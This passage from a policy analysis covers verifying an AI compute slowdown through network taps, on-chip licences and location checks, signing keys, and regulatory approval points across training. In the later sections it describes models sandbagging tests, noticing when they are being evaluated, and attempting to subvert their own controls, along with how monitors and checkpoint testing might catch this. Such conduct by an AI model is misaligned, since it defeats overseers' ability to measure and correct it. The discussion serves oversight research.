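According to the documentation for *Fides*, an open-source software version of a network tap, Amodo divided its field's work into 17 streams and rated four as active, six as not started and seven as not on track, with memory wipes uncertain. Those numbers add up to 18, so one stream may appear twice, but either way most of the work was behind schedule or had not begun. What the tap should hash is still unsettled. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* lists options from the whole packet to only its contents. Hashing the whole packet is simpler,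 but companies don't usually keep the headers, and without them the owner couldn't reproduce the hash.

### Money and time

Published cost estimates cover only parts of a verification system. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps between a data centre and the outside world would initially cost less than 0.01 per cent as much as the data centre itself. Optical taps inside it would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent and would probably sample the traffic rather than capture it all. For a $10 billion data centre, that is less than $1 million at the edge and $20 million to $150 million inside. Copper cables within racks are harder to tap. The equipment would need at least a year of development before manufacturing could start.

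The edge taps look cheap partly because the technology is already on sale. The Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its traffic, and existing hardware can process 800 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration version of their gateway in a few months. These figures exclude the guards, the shielding against hidden signals, the storage of the original data and the joint cluster, and nobody has published a full cost for these items.

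The MIRI paper sets design targets rather than forecasts. The whole system should cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and be deployed within weeks or months. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, though they expected bandwidth limits to need only minor changes to existing equipment. A tested system of taps and reruns would not be ready for a compute cap that began in January 2027, so inspectors would have to begin with guards, cameras, power meters and control over the network cables.

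## Controls built into AI chips

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls the chip) that reports on or restricts the chip's use. Unlike guards, cameras and network taps, which somebody has to install or staff at every site, it could cover millions of chips without inspectors present. But it has to withstand tampering by the chip's owner, which has physical possession of the chip and can work on it for months.

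Nearly all of these mechanisms rely on digital signatures. A chip or a regulator signs messages with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed a message and that nobody has altered it, but can't produce a valid signature.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this takes. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most

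200 × t / 2 km

away. A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,000 km. A circle of that size around Singapore takes in Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta but no part of mainland China. The owner can delay the reply but can't send it faster than light, so a short delay shows that the chip is nearby, while a long one shows very little.

Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip has to be inside all of their circles. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) reviews ways of combining the measurements, including one that still works if an attacker controls some of the landmarks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance adds only a third of a millisecond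 to the round trip. This accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but may not be enough to tell Hong Kong from the mainland, because most of Hong Kong lies within 20 miles of it.

In a slowdown, most chips would not cross a border, so location checks would mainly keep the chip inventory up to date. Every declared chip could respond to a check each day, and inspectors could visit any site where chips had stopped responding. The checks wouldn't show that an owner had moved chips from a monitored hall to a building across the road. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that the checks also don't work on chips in transit or in a warehouse, since a chip has to be switched on and connected before it can respond.

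The main weakness is the network between the chip and the landmark. Ordinary internet traffic takes indirect routes, so a verifier who wants a tighter estimate may assume a speed well below 200 km per millisecond. An unusually direct connection could then make a chip look closer than it is. Assuming the full speed of light in fibre mostly avoids this mistake, but makes the circles larger.

Recent chips could get the feature through a firmware update. For older chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest a check that needs no electronics. The regulator picks serial numbers at random and gives the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in one group of 1,056, so a few requests would add little work.

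### Signed reports from the chip

A chip can also sign a statement about itself, which is called attestation. Nvidia's H100 already does this in a limited form. Nvidia fuses a unique key into each chip at the factory. The chip checks its firmware's signature when it starts and can then report which firmware it is running.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors check serial numbers first, then have the powered-on chip produce a signature as confirmation. This would help them detect dummy equipment like that alleged in the Super Micro case, because a dummy has no key to sign with.

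For a slowdown, the chip's report would also have to cover the work the chip does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that Nvidia's H100s already have counters for FLOP, memory accesses, power use and traffic to other chips. An auditor could use these counters to check a cooperating company's compute log. But Nvidia built them for finding faults, and software can access them through the firmware, so a hostile owner might be able to falsify the counts. A tamper-resistant meter would need new hardware.

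Each chip would have to report which other chips it exchanged data with, as well as its total work. Otherwise, twenty thousand chips could each report a modest amount of work and together carry out one very large training run. The records of data exchange would let an inspector add up the parts of a run without counting anything twice.

The chip would also have to protect the report from the owner's software. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. Intel's version, SGX, has had repeated security failures. In April 2025, such protection on AI chips didn't yet cover work shared among several chips, though Nvidia had suggested it would add this in its next generation. Ansari's rating of workload reports relies on that 2025 description, so newer chips may already have made it out of date.

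### Licences that expire

An offline licence lets a chip work only for as long as a regulator has authorised. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives the most detailed firmware design. Each licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work.

1. When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a licence with a valid signature, the right chip identity and a licence number higher than any used before.
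2. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
3. The meter counts down while the chip runs.
4. At zero, the chip stops computing until the owner supplies another licence.

The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can request the file separately and copy it to the chip. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which an H100 running at about 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week.

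Petrie suggests storing the permanent record of old licences in microscopic fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses one fuse, 100 fuses last less than two years with weekly licences and nearly eight years with four-week licences. But a longer licence also lets a chip run for longer after the regulator has decided to stop it. Alternatively, the chip could generate a new request each time for the regulator to sign and return. This needs no record of old licences but requires more contact with the regulator.

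A regulator could license each chip to run for a set number of clock cycles. It could use the licences to enforce a pause on particular chips, ration a company's total compute or cut off chips that were missing at an inspection. The licences can't enforce a cap on capabilities compute, because clock cycles only measure how long a chip runs, and a chip serving customers uses up its allowance as fast as one training a model.

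Licences combined with location checks can be used to disable chips remotely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that switch themselves off or limit their functions after moving to an unauthorised area, though it presents this as a supplement to export controls. Other designs would slow the chip instead. Ansari describes one from the research organisation RAND that cuts an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance. A million H100s slowed this much would still match 10,000 running normally, enough to pass the limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about three days if the slowed chips could work together efficiently.

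Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and that chips already sold could receive it through an update. The update works only on chips with certain security features, such as rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling older firmware without the restriction. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has rollback protection, but Scher and Thiergart think the current version probably isn't secure enough and that licensing may need new chips. The owner also has to install the update. A government could compel known owners to install it or make it a condition of future purchases, but whoever runs a hidden site would leave the old firmware in place.

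A licence check built into the circuits would be harder to remove. Ansari summarises a later hardware design by Petrie that spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each able to disable a piece of essential logic. At 40,000 transistors per block, they would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks each block would need more than 40,000 transistors once designers add defences against attackers who measure or disturb the chip while it checks a signature.

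### Limits on links between chips

Chips could also have built-in limits on how fast they exchange data with chips outside an approved group. These would serve the same purpose as the external bandwidth limits described in the previous section. Ansari traces one version to a request for comments in which the US government suggested a limit of less than 1 gigabyte a second outside the group.

That is about a thousand times looser than the limit Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, sending one full update of 1.34 terabytes at 1 gigabyte a second takes about 22 minutes. Ordinary training needs an exchange every 10 seconds or so, so the chips would spend almost all their time waiting. With a method that exchanges updates only every 500 steps, they would compute for 83 minutes and then wait for 22, losing about a fifth of their time. Developers have trained models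 of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, but nobody knows whether such methods can match frontier training.

No chip has such a governance limit today, and a limit built into a chip's circuits can't be added to chips already installed. External limits on cables and switches would be available sooner, so there is little reason to delay a slowdown until the on-chip version is ready.

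### A secure processor beside the chip

The most ambitious design would let the parties change the rules without changing the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip, or several together, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could encrypt them, keep records and combine those records with records from other enclosures. The chip's owner could then prove that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number or how the model works.

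The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as blocking training above a FLOP limit, requiring approval from several governments before a large run, or requiring automatic tests during training and stopping the run if the model scored too high. Such tests would work only if nobody had trained the model to underperform on them, and Petrie and colleagues call ensuring this a very difficult open problem. Depending on the agreement, anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set the rules.

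The enclosure would erase the keys inside if someone opened it, and could also destroy the chip by blowing many tiny fuses. This mechanism would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The guarantee processor would need regular firmware updates, perhaps every three months, and would block the AI chip if the updates stopped.

Of all the on-chip controls, this one would contribute most to a slowdown, because it could enforce almost any limit that software can measure. It's also the furthest from working. The enclosure has to resist tampering by a state that owns it, and Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions may have to compromise on security. Nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic went through another processor. The parties would also have to inspect the design and monitor the factories, because a back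 door added during manufacture could affect every unit.

### How ready these mechanisms are

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a production system or working prototype. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Those that require R&D are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The table compares the relevant ratings with other evidence.

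| Mechanism | Possible on installed chips? | Ansari's rating | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location from signal delay | Yes, on recent chips | Near-term | H100 prototype; Nvidia software already in use |
| Signed report of identity and firmware | Yes, on H100s | Near-term | Nvidia sells it as a security feature |
| Tamper-resistant compute meter | No; existing counters are a weak substitute | Requires R&D | None newer |
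| Offline licence | Perhaps, through firmware | Requires R&D | Petrie estimated six months for a firmware version |
| Limits on links, built into the chip | No | Speculative | None newer |
| Secure processor and enclosure | No | Requires R&D | High physical security could take several years |

Ansari's rating for location checks now looks too low. Several months after Ansari, Avellar and Grunewald listed them among ten methods that could be in place within about a year. Under Ansari's definition, a working prototype would put them in the top category. The two papers cite the same earlier study but give different costs. Ansari puts setup and maintenance at less than $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware alone at less than $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Both estimates are tiny compared with the price of the chips.

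The lower ratings have held up better. The other nine methods on Avellar and Grunewald's list are inspections, audits and checks on documents or customers, and none is an on-chip meter or licence. But their paper covers export controls, so it isn't a full test of the ratings.

The security a mechanism needs depends on who owns the chip. Ansari expects commercial owners to look mostly for software flaws, which existing protections can address. Well-funded groups could attack the hardware of selected chips. A government could alter individual chips in a specialised laboratory, but altering thousands would be extremely expensive. Ansari therefore argues that a treaty doesn't need perfect protection against states, as long as an attack leaves traces an inspector can find. Inspectors would still have to look for those traces, so on-chip controls would supplement inspections.

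### What Nvidia and governments have done

Nvidia announced its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional tool. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer companies that rent out AI chips. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). A new compliance chief will report to both Nvidia's chief executive and its board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

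Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. The chips the tool now covers would amount to about 250,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1 per cent of the world's AI compute, even if all of them were as powerful as a B200. The requirement also excludes the large American cloud companies, which own most of the remaining compute.

Nvidia has opposed controls that can disable a chip. In an August 2025 post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw that attackers could exploit. He distinguished it from optional software that the user controls, such as the function that finds a lost phone. Fleet Intelligence was optional in this sense when customers could decline it, but it will no longer be optional for neoclouds abroad. However, it monitors chips and doesn't switch them off.

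The post came days after China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged back doors in the H20. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Beijing would probably react similarly to a slowdown that depended on controls designed and signed by an American company. Chinese chipmakers would have to build equivalent controls, and each side would need to examine the other's.

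The US Congress has moved closer to requiring location checks. A House committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Neither house had yet passed the combined bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass at up to 65 per cent.

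The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year after passage to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Regular on-site audits would also qualify, so signal-delay checks wouldn't be mandatory. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could prepare for the audits because they would be periodic rather than surprise, and that a year is too long to wait.

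The chip industry questions whether tracking is practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him tracking was feasible. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

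The bill's scope limits its usefulness for a slowdown more than its deadline does. The bill covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, which leaves out the large majority that stay in the United States. It would give engineers and officials experience with location checks, but a slowdown would need a separate law for domestic chips.

### How long until most compute has the controls

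Controls that need new hardware start with a share of zero. If every new chip carries the control and the world's stock keeps growing 2.5 times a year, as in the earlier estimate for chip tracking, the share of compute covered after t years is

1 − 2.5^(−t).

It reaches half after nine months and 90 per cent after two and a half years.

Designing the controls takes longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, and then 4 years for the controls to become widespread. At the present growth rate, coverage would reach 97 per cent by the end of those last 4 years. The table starts from about 55 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, a projection from the sales figures used earlier, and does not account for scrapped chips.

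| All new chips carry the control from | H100-equivalents sold without it | Covers half of compute | Covers 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 55 million | October 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Mid-2028 | About 220 million | Spring 2029 | End of 2030 |
| January 2031 | About 2.1 billion | October 2031 | Mid-2033 |

The first row would require a control that is ready now, and only location checks come close. The last row assumes four more years of growth at the current rate, which power supplies and factories may not allow. If the stock grows by only 50 per cent a year, coverage takes 20 months to reach 50 per cent and almost six years to reach 90 per cent. A slowdown that reduced demand for new chips would therefore delay the switch to chips with controls.

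As with untracked chips, the number of chips without controls doesn't fall even as their share of the total shrinks. In the second row, the remaining 10 per cent at the end of 2030 would be about 220 million H100-equivalents, several times the world's stock today. The parties would have to keep the older chips at monitored sites, update their firmware where possible, or retire them. Controls would reduce the number of inspectors needed at sites with new chips, but the older chips would still need the outside checks.

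### Who holds the signing keys

Whoever holds a licensing key can decide which chips work, and a thief with a copy can issue unlimited licences. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, for example two out of three. If each key independently had a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of a thief getting at least two would be about 0.03 per cent. Requiring only two signatures also keeps chips running if one regulator is offline or refuses to sign. Requiring all three would make forgery harder still, but any one regulator could then shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign.

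Sharing the licensing key still leaves the system dependent on the chipmaker. In the firmware design, the regulators' public keys are part of the firmware, and the chip accepts any firmware the chipmaker has signed. Anyone with the chipmaker's signing key could therefore replace the regulators' keys or remove the licence check. Petrie warns that this could happen through theft or through an employee, and thinks the chipmaker shouldn't decide who gets licences because it has its own commercial interests. The parties to a slowdown would have to control firmware approval as carefully as licence approval.

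Even if nobody steals the keys, a government could misuse them by withholding licences from a company it disliked, or from another country during an unrelated dispute. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist this, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has no power to disable a nuclear plant remotely. Petrie and colleagues discuss irrevocably permitting some workloads, so that no later rule could block them. If small clusters and existing customer services had that protection, a regulator could stop frontier training without being able to switch off a hospital's computers.

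A mistake could do as much damage as an abuse of power. If every chip's licence expired on the same day, one failed renewal would stop them all. If the licences lasted four weeks and their expiry dates were spread evenly, a one-day outage would stop about 4 per cent of chips. Storing spare licences on each chip would prevent even that, but an owner could keep using the spares after regulators ordered a halt. Faulty firmware is harder to plan for, since rollback protection can prevent owners from reinstalling the last version that worked. Regulators could limit the damage by releasing each update to a small group of chips first.

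### What a weakness in cryptography would change

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* names no algorithms and describes no immediate threat to the public. It says the newer US post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Neither company has said anything about AI chips, so what follows is inference.

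If the weaknesses let someone forge signatures of a type used in chips, that person could write licences no regulator had approved, or fake the signed replies in a location check. Firmware with a forged signature would be the most serious case, because it could turn off every control at once.

Whether engineers could repair a broken signature method depends on where it is stored. In the firmware version of offline licensing, an update could replace the signature method for licences. But the chip's first check, which decides whether to accept an update, relies on keys and often circuits fixed at the factory. If that check used a broken method, owners might have to replace the chips. Every security block in the hardware version has the same problem, because the design uses ECDSA, a widely used signature method that isn't among the post-quantum standards, and stores its keys in memory that can't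 be changed.

New designs could use post-quantum signatures from the start, or require two signatures based on different mathematics. Either option would take more space. An ECDSA signature of the usual strength is 64 bytes, while the smallest signature in ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standard, is 2,420 bytes. The extra size matters little for firmware, but would make it even harder to fit a complete check into each of 10,000 tiny blocks.

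## Approval points before, during and after training

On-chip licences can hold back a training run, but somebody has to decide when to issue them. At an approval point, development stops until a named body permits it to continue. This could happen before a large run starts, during the run, before people and agents inside the company use the model, before they use it for AI research, or before release. Reviewers know least before the run, because the model doesn't exist yet. They know most by release, but the company may already have been using the model for months.

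### Before a large run starts

Before training, there is no model to test, so reviewers have to work from documents. The training plan gives the amount of compute, the data and the tasks for reinforcement learning. Tests of the previous model show what problems the company already has. Developers can also forecast the new model's loss from smaller runs, but that forecast doesn't show which new abilities will appear. Reviewers can judge security best, because the building, the access rules and the staff are already in place. The weights become worth stealing during the run, so security has to be ready before it starts.

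*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would require permission before training begins. Only authorised operators could run a cluster above a set size, and licences would block unauthorised runs from starting. The paper compares this to payroll tax, which employers withhold before they pay wages. Fines and the seizure of chips would come later, like the collection of unpaid tax.

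They reject tests of dangerous abilities as the main trigger because such tests miss failures nobody has thought of. They would use broad capability tests to adjust the compute threshold, for example when a model reaches a given score with less compute than earlier models needed. Their example thresholds are 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster and 10^25 FLOP for a training run. A cluster at the first threshold has about 100,000 H100s and would pass the second in three days, which leaves little time for a review that begins after the run starts.

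A delay at this stage wastes little computing power because the company can use the chips to serve customers or run experiments. For the same reason, it may also gain little time, as modelling of Anthropic's six-week delay suggested.

### Saved checkpoints and tests during a run

A checkpoint is a stored copy of a partly trained model from which training can resume. It contains the weights, the running averages that the training software uses to calculate its next adjustments, and a record of how far the run has got through the data. In a common setup this takes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. Testers need only the weights, which take up 2 terabytes. Companies already save checkpoints because hardware failures interrupt training. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B.

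Reviewers can use the same copies to test a model before its training is finished.

1. At an agreed point, the company saves a checkpoint and gives the reviewers its hash.
2. Engineers load the weights onto a separate group of chips.
3. They give this copy a short course of post-training, the training that follows pretraining. A model straight from pretraining only continues text, and could fail a test that it would pass after a little instruction.
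4. The reviewers test the copy and compare the results with the forecast made before the run.
5. They approve the next stretch of training, ask for changes or refuse. After a refusal, the company can return to an earlier checkpoint and change the data or the tasks.

The tests need access to the weights, so the reviewers would probably be embedded evaluators or government staff working inside the company.

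A company can continue training during the tests or pause until it has the results. About 290,000 H100-equivalents perform 10^25 FLOP a day at the training speed assumed earlier. If training continued through a five-day review, the run would grow by 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B but only 5 per cent of a 10^27 FLOP run. Pausing would idle about 7 million chip-hours a day, at a cost of $14 million if a chip-hour is assumed to cost $2, unless the company finds other work for the chips.

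The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a run. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra compute. Spacing tests by multiples of compute makes sense because each doubling tends to bring a similar improvement, but it leaves long gaps late in a run. In a 100-day run, fourfold steps counted back from the end fall on days 25 and 6, so there would be no test in the last 75 days until the run ended. Testing at every doubling would add one on day 50.

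Tests very early in training are of little use because the new model is still weaker than its predecessor. A rule could therefore require the first test when the new model's loss matches that of the company's best existing model. This trigger would also account for better algorithms, since a more efficient run would reach it sooner.

### What a partly trained model can hide

A model can improve steadily and still acquire an ability suddenly. Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps and the model has to get every step right. If it succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, it completes the attack in 0.5 per cent of attempts. At 95 per cent per step it completes 8 per cent, and at 99 per cent it completes 61 per cent. If these were the results at three successive checkpoints, a test of complete attacks would show almost no danger at the first and serious danger at the last. Reviewers can get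 earlier warning by testing the steps separately and calculating how much a small improvement in them would raise the success rate of the whole attack.

A checkpoint taken before the end of pretraining can also understate the finished model's performance. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the model in the final stage, and many save their best data for it, so performance can rise quickly over the last few days. Testers can partly correct for this by putting their copy through a short version of that stage.

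Reinforcement learning can add much more ability after pretraining. The comparison of GPT-4o and o1 showed that two models with the same loss after pretraining can end up with very different abilities. A model that passes its tests at the end of pretraining therefore needs new tests during and after reinforcement learning, and again if the company later gives it better tools.

Some models may also underperform on tests on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Apollo Research lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, among the reasons testing only a finished model isn't enough. Testing a series of saved checkpoints might help. If test scores stop rising while the loss keeps falling, reviewers have reason to check for sandbagging by training a copy of the model further on the tested tasks.

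Continuous reinforcement learning makes it unclear when a run ends. A company might update a model every week using what it learned from recent tasks. If each update to a 10^27 FLOP model used 10^24 FLOP, a rule that required approval for any update above 5 per cent of the original compute would never apply. If the rule counted the updates together, it would require approval after 50 weeks, by which time the model could have changed a great deal. The rule would therefore also need a fixed interval, such as three months, after which the current version counts as a new model.

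### Before use inside the company

Once training ends, reviewers can test the complete model and examine the monitoring and permissions that will govern its use. If they wait until release, the company may already be using the model internally, and a model that is never released would never get this review. In August an Anthropic risk report described an unreleased model, "Model 2", that the company used heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation. Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

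*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that embedded evaluators cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the model's alignment. Their work should be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. A quarterly report could arrive after a 100-day run had passed most of its approval points, so the escalation route would matter more for approval decisions.

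Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. The claims concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors.

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
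- Monitors would detect subversive reasoning.

Reviewers can examine the first claim during reinforcement learning, and the second and fourth before internal use begins. The third requires a record of internal use, so it can't be a condition for starting that use. It could be a condition for using the model for AI research, after a period of limited and closely monitored work elsewhere in the company.

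Reviewers can use such a record to calculate an upper limit on how often the model makes attempts. If it completes n independent tasks with no detected attempts, they can be 95 per cent confident that it makes detectable attempts in fewer than about 3/n of such tasks. At 10,000 tasks a day, the limit is about one in 47,000 after a 14-day wait and one in 200,000 after 60 days. If the monitors catch only half of all attempts, the true rate could be twice as high. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in AI research, where it has more opportunity to influence its successor.

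While the company waits, its staff keep using the previous model, so the delay deprives them only of the new model's improvements. Those may be small for office work but large for research that the new model could do unaided.

### Before release

By release, reviewers have the finished model, its internal record and the safeguards meant to stop customers from misusing it. Government specialists may judge some of the dangers better than a company can, because they know about classified weapons and cyberattack methods. A delay costs the company sales and may lose it customers to competitors. Even so, Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities.

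An approval point here can prevent misuse by customers, but not theft of the weights or harm done by the company's own agents, both of which can happen months earlier.

### What current law requires

Current law mostly requires companies to notify or publish, and leaves them free to proceed. Under the EU AI Act, a company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP of training compute. It doesn't have to wait for an answer before training. The Commission can later demand that the company restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it.

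California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for later modifications. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, by the time they deploy each new frontier model, a report on it. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes several recent state laws as requiring companies to publicly describe their safety practices.

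The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary review in which a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The review covers only models that score highly enough on a classified test of cyber capabilities. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

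Amodei's principles for legislation would apply earlier, at the start of training and of internal use. As Lifland quotes them, government agencies or testers they license would examine the models as well as the companies themselves, and any decision to block a model would follow "a well-defined administrative process". Lifland supports the power to block models but expects contested judgement calls, given the state of the science. Bills before Congress would also let the government block models, but none has become law.

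| Rule or proposal | Earliest approval point or duty | Must the company wait for permission? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice when the company knows that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP | No |
| SB 53 | Published safety framework, then a report by deployment | No |
| US executive order | Voluntary government access before release | No |
| Amodei's principles | Risk assessment when training begins | Only if the government blocks the run or the model |
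| Compute Pause Button | Authorisation before a run above the threshold | Yes |

A power to block and a duty to obtain permission differ most when the reviewer is slow, because a company that needs permission must wait for the reviewer to agree, while one that doesn't can proceed until the reviewer objects.

### Anthropic's decisions in November 2026

Anthropic set approval points for itself and later changed them. Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's main argument was that the risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down.

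Nine months later it announced several delays anyway. The longest put off pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said this was because the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he writes "We recently decided" but doesn't name a committee or outside body, or define the standard. The company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

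Outsiders can't easily tell such a delay from the normal gap between runs. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next six weeks on post-training anyway. Another replies that a false announcement would probably provoke a whistleblower. Compute logs could help settle the question, but Anthropic treats compute and training information as too commercially sensitive to publish, so only its embedded evaluators could check.

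Other changes are easier to interpret as a sacrifice. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Investors did not seem alarmed, since the shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement.

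Anthropic's 14-day wait is an experiment, and no specific event triggered it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company waits after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Anthropic decides which models qualify. To verify the wait, an evaluator would need the date training ended and the log of what the model did over the next two weeks.

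Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models, postponing some launches, because it found that its misuse classifiers, the programs that look for dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, also quotes Amodei as saying that the company had limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. Anyone can see whether Anthropic has released a new model, but they would need the classifiers' test results to judge whether the pause is justified or when it should end.

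Press coverage did not clearly distinguish these decisions. Johnson's article opens by saying the six-week delay applied to a model's release, but it applied to the pretraining of the next model. A company could keep a promise to delay one and break a promise to delay the other, so an agreement would have to specify the approval point for each.

### A sample schedule for a run of 10^27 FLOP

The schedule below assumes a training run of 10^27 FLOP on 290,000 H100-equivalents, which would take 100 days. Pretraining takes the first 70 days and reinforcement learning the other 30. Days when the run is stopped don't count. The deadlines are illustrative, except for the 90-day wait, which is the upper end of Amodei's suggested range.

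| Approval point | What reviewers examine | Deadline | If the reviewer is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Training plan, weight security, record of the previous model, rehearsal of an emergency stop | 30 days from application | The run doesn't start |
| Day 20, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Abilities of a copy after brief post-training, compared with the forecast | 5 days; training continues | Training stops on day 25 |
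| Day 40, 4 × 10^26 FLOP | The same tests, with extra training to look for hidden ability | 5 days; training continues | Training stops on day 45 |
| Day 70, end of pretraining | Full ability tests, and the tasks and graders for reinforcement learning | 7 days; training waits | Reinforcement learning doesn't start |
| Day 85, 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Abilities, and signs that training rewards cheating or subversion | 3 days; training continues | Training stops on day 88 |
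| Day 100, before internal use | Abilities, alignment, permissions and tests of the monitors | 14 days | Safety testing only |
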